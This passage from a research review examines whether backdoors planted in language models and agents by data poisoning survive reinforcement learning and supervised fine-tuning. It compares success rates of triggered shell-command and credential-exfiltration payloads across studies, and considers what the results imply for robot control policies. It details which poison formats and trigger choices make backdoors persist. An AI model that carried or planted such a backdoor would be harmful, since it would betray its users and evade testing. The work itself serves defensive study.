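The attack succeeded far more often in larger models. With the ordinary string, the 4B model ran the planted command in about half of all single attempts after reinforcement learning, compared with one in nine for the 1.7B model and fewer than one in 100 for the 0.6B model. All three models were trained on the same amount of text with the same share of poison. Larger models may learn the link between the string and the command better before reinforcement learning, so their higher final rates do not by themselves show that reinforcement learning removes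 less of it.

The single-attempt rate was lower after reinforcement learning than after DPO in five of the six cases and slightly higher in the sixth, the 4B model with the ordinary string. With the rare string, it fell by about a fifth in the 4B model and by half or more in the smaller ones. In a separate 1.7B run with less poison, it fell from 5.2% to 2.2%. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have worn down the weaker backdoors while leaving the strongest one intact.

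There were only three training runs, and their results varied widely. The rate at which the 4B model succeeded at least once with the rare string ranged from 6.9% to 24.2% before reinforcement learning and from 3.8% to 20.0% after it, so both the lowest and highest results fell.

The rare-string backdoor also worked on only a minority of prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of success per attempt, the model would produce the command at least once in 32 attempts on about 44% of prompts. It did so on only 10.5%, so a tester who tried only a few prompts could easily miss the backdoor. On the prompts that did work, the model produced the command in roughly one answer in six.

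The form of the poisoned text made a large difference. The results in the table come from documents that state the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. When Hu and colleagues instead used sample conversations that demonstrated the behavior, the 4B model's rate of at least one success after reinforcement learning was 3.2% with the ordinary string and zero with the rare one. A backdoor's survival therefore depends on how the model learned it, as it did in the experiments on robot models.

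### Whether the practice tasks contained the trigger

Hu and colleagues describe their reinforcement learning data as clean but do not report whether any of the 200 tasks contained a trigger. The rare string would almost certainly not appear by accident. A path containing "anthropic" could appear, but this is unlikely in general shell exercises, and the poisoned models never produced the planted command on 300 similar test prompts.

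Training on a task that contained the trigger would also have corrected the model many times. With 16 answers per task and ten passes through the data, the model would have answered that task about 160 times. The 4B model would have run the planted command in roughly half of those answers, which should have earned less reward than correct ones because the command does not solve the task. The stable success rate is therefore easier to explain if the trigger never appeared.

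If it did not, premise 2 held exactly, and the declines in the weaker backdoors must have come from interference. Weight decay was far too weak to cause them, since at the published settings it would shrink a weight by less than 0.01% over the whole stage. In that case, reinforcement learning improved the 4B model's ordinary work as an agent and left its response to an unseen trigger almost unchanged.

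Lai and colleagues found that when the prompts do contain the trigger, the backdoor can grow stronger if the planted behavior receives more reward than the model's own attempts.

### Supervised training and reinforcement learning compared

Hu and colleagues' supervised stage can't measure how much of a backdoor supervised training erases, because the models did not know the format of the requests before this stage and their success rates were therefore low. With the ordinary string, the 4B model's single-attempt success rate rose from 3.8% to 48.7% during the stage, because learning to act as an agent also let the model act on what it had learned from the poison.

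Zhan and colleagues measured erosion more directly. They planted a backdoor in three coding models that already understood the format. An unusual comment in a program made the model send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. They then applied 3,000 clean supervised updates and 150 steps of reinforcement learning:

| Model | Attack success at the start | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
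|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Nearly all the loss occurred during supervised training. Each rate comes from 100 trials, so the small changes during reinforcement learning could easily be due to chance. In a second test, which placed the trigger earlier in the task, the 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, which could also be due to chance.

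This table alone does not show that reinforcement learning weakens backdoors less than supervised training does. The supervised stage had 20 times as many steps and came first, so it may have removed whatever was easy to remove. Reinforcement learning also did little to improve the models' performance on ordinary tasks. Of 300 software tasks, the 3B model solved 20 both before and after, the 7B model went from 20 to 27, and the 30B model went from 16 to 14. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether improving an agent disturbs its backdoor.

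Two other experiments applied reinforcement learning straight after the poisoned supervised stage. In *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025), GRPO raised an agent's success at ordinary tasks by about 10 percentage points, but the attack still succeeded 99.6% of the time after three passes through the data. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), attack success in a 4B coding agent went from 94.8% to 96.2% over twelve steps, while the agent recovered the ordinary performance it had lost when the researchers planted the backdoor. So the order of the stages probably doesn't fully explain why the backdoors survived in the experiment by Zhan and colleagues.

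However, a backdoor can weaken considerably while its success rate stays this close to 100%. If the log-odds of the planted behavior fell from 10 to 5.5, the success rate would drop only from 99.995% to 99.6%. Researchers could detect this by recording the probability the model assigns to the planted response, as well as counting successes.

Zhan and colleagues used this probability to study why supervised training erodes a backdoor. They define the backdoor loss as the negative log-probability of the planted response when the trigger is present. One clean update changes it by approximately

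−η G_b · G_c

where η is the learning rate, and G_b and G_c are the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. This is the same kind of inner product that predicts interference between two states of a control policy. It was negative for all three models, which predicts that clean training will raise the backdoor loss and so weaken the backdoor, as it did. The initial strength of the link mattered too. Among versions of a backdoored model with similar gradients, the weakest kept a success rate of 23% after supervised training and the strongest up to 95%. The calculation covers supervised updates only.

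*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports over 99% persistence for its P-Trojan backdoor, but only through rounds of supervised fine-tuning.

### How far the results apply to control policies

These experiments support the conclusion that a control policy can improve through practice on its own outputs and still keep a backdoor whose trigger it never encounters. They don't reliably indicate how often this will happen in a small robot controller, mainly because the training is so different.

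Hu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning for about 60 batches and at most about 250 updates, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. A typical online run for a walking robot makes at least 250,000 updates at around 3 × 10⁻⁴. With the Adam optimizer, each update moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. If every update pushed in the same direction, a weight could move by about 0.005 in the language model and 75 in the walker. Real updates partly cancel out, and large networks can change their behavior with much smaller movements, but the walker's training still has far more opportunity to disturb a backdoor.

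GRPO has no critic, but a poisoned walker may have one, and that critic might restore the planted action or, if its estimates become unstable, help disrupt it. Hu and colleagues also penalized departures from the earlier model's answers, and training on a model's own outputs tends to change it less even without such a penalty. Off-policy control algorithms such as TD3 often lack both of these limits on change.

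The planted behaviors also differ. A small change in a language model's probabilities usually leaves a shell command intact when the model produces it, because the command either contains the attacker's address or does not. But a walker's continuous torques can drift gradually, with less predictable effects.

The effect of model size is harder to judge. In *Sleeper Agents*, reinforcement learning removed backdoors from small models more easily than from large ones, and the declines with the rare string in Hu and colleagues' experiments fit that pattern. In the supervised experiments with Llama, however, the smaller model had the most durable backdoor. A walking controller is thousands of times smaller than Hu and colleagues' smallest model, so the pattern in the first two studies would suggest that its backdoor is fragile, but extending a trend that far, across different kinds of network,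 is little better than a guess.

The language experiments use a fixed list of prompts, so they also don't show how often a walker would encounter the trigger as its gait changes. They are most relevant to triggers that the environment can't produce, such as BAFFLE's white patch.

The results probably carry over best to vision-language-action models, which are closest to language models in size and training. The models in *Simple Recipe Works* kept their earlier skills through on-policy reinforcement learning, so a backdoor could plausibly survive it too if its trigger never appears during that training. Survival is much less certain for a small walker trained with TD3, because the training is long and there is evidence that small networks forget.
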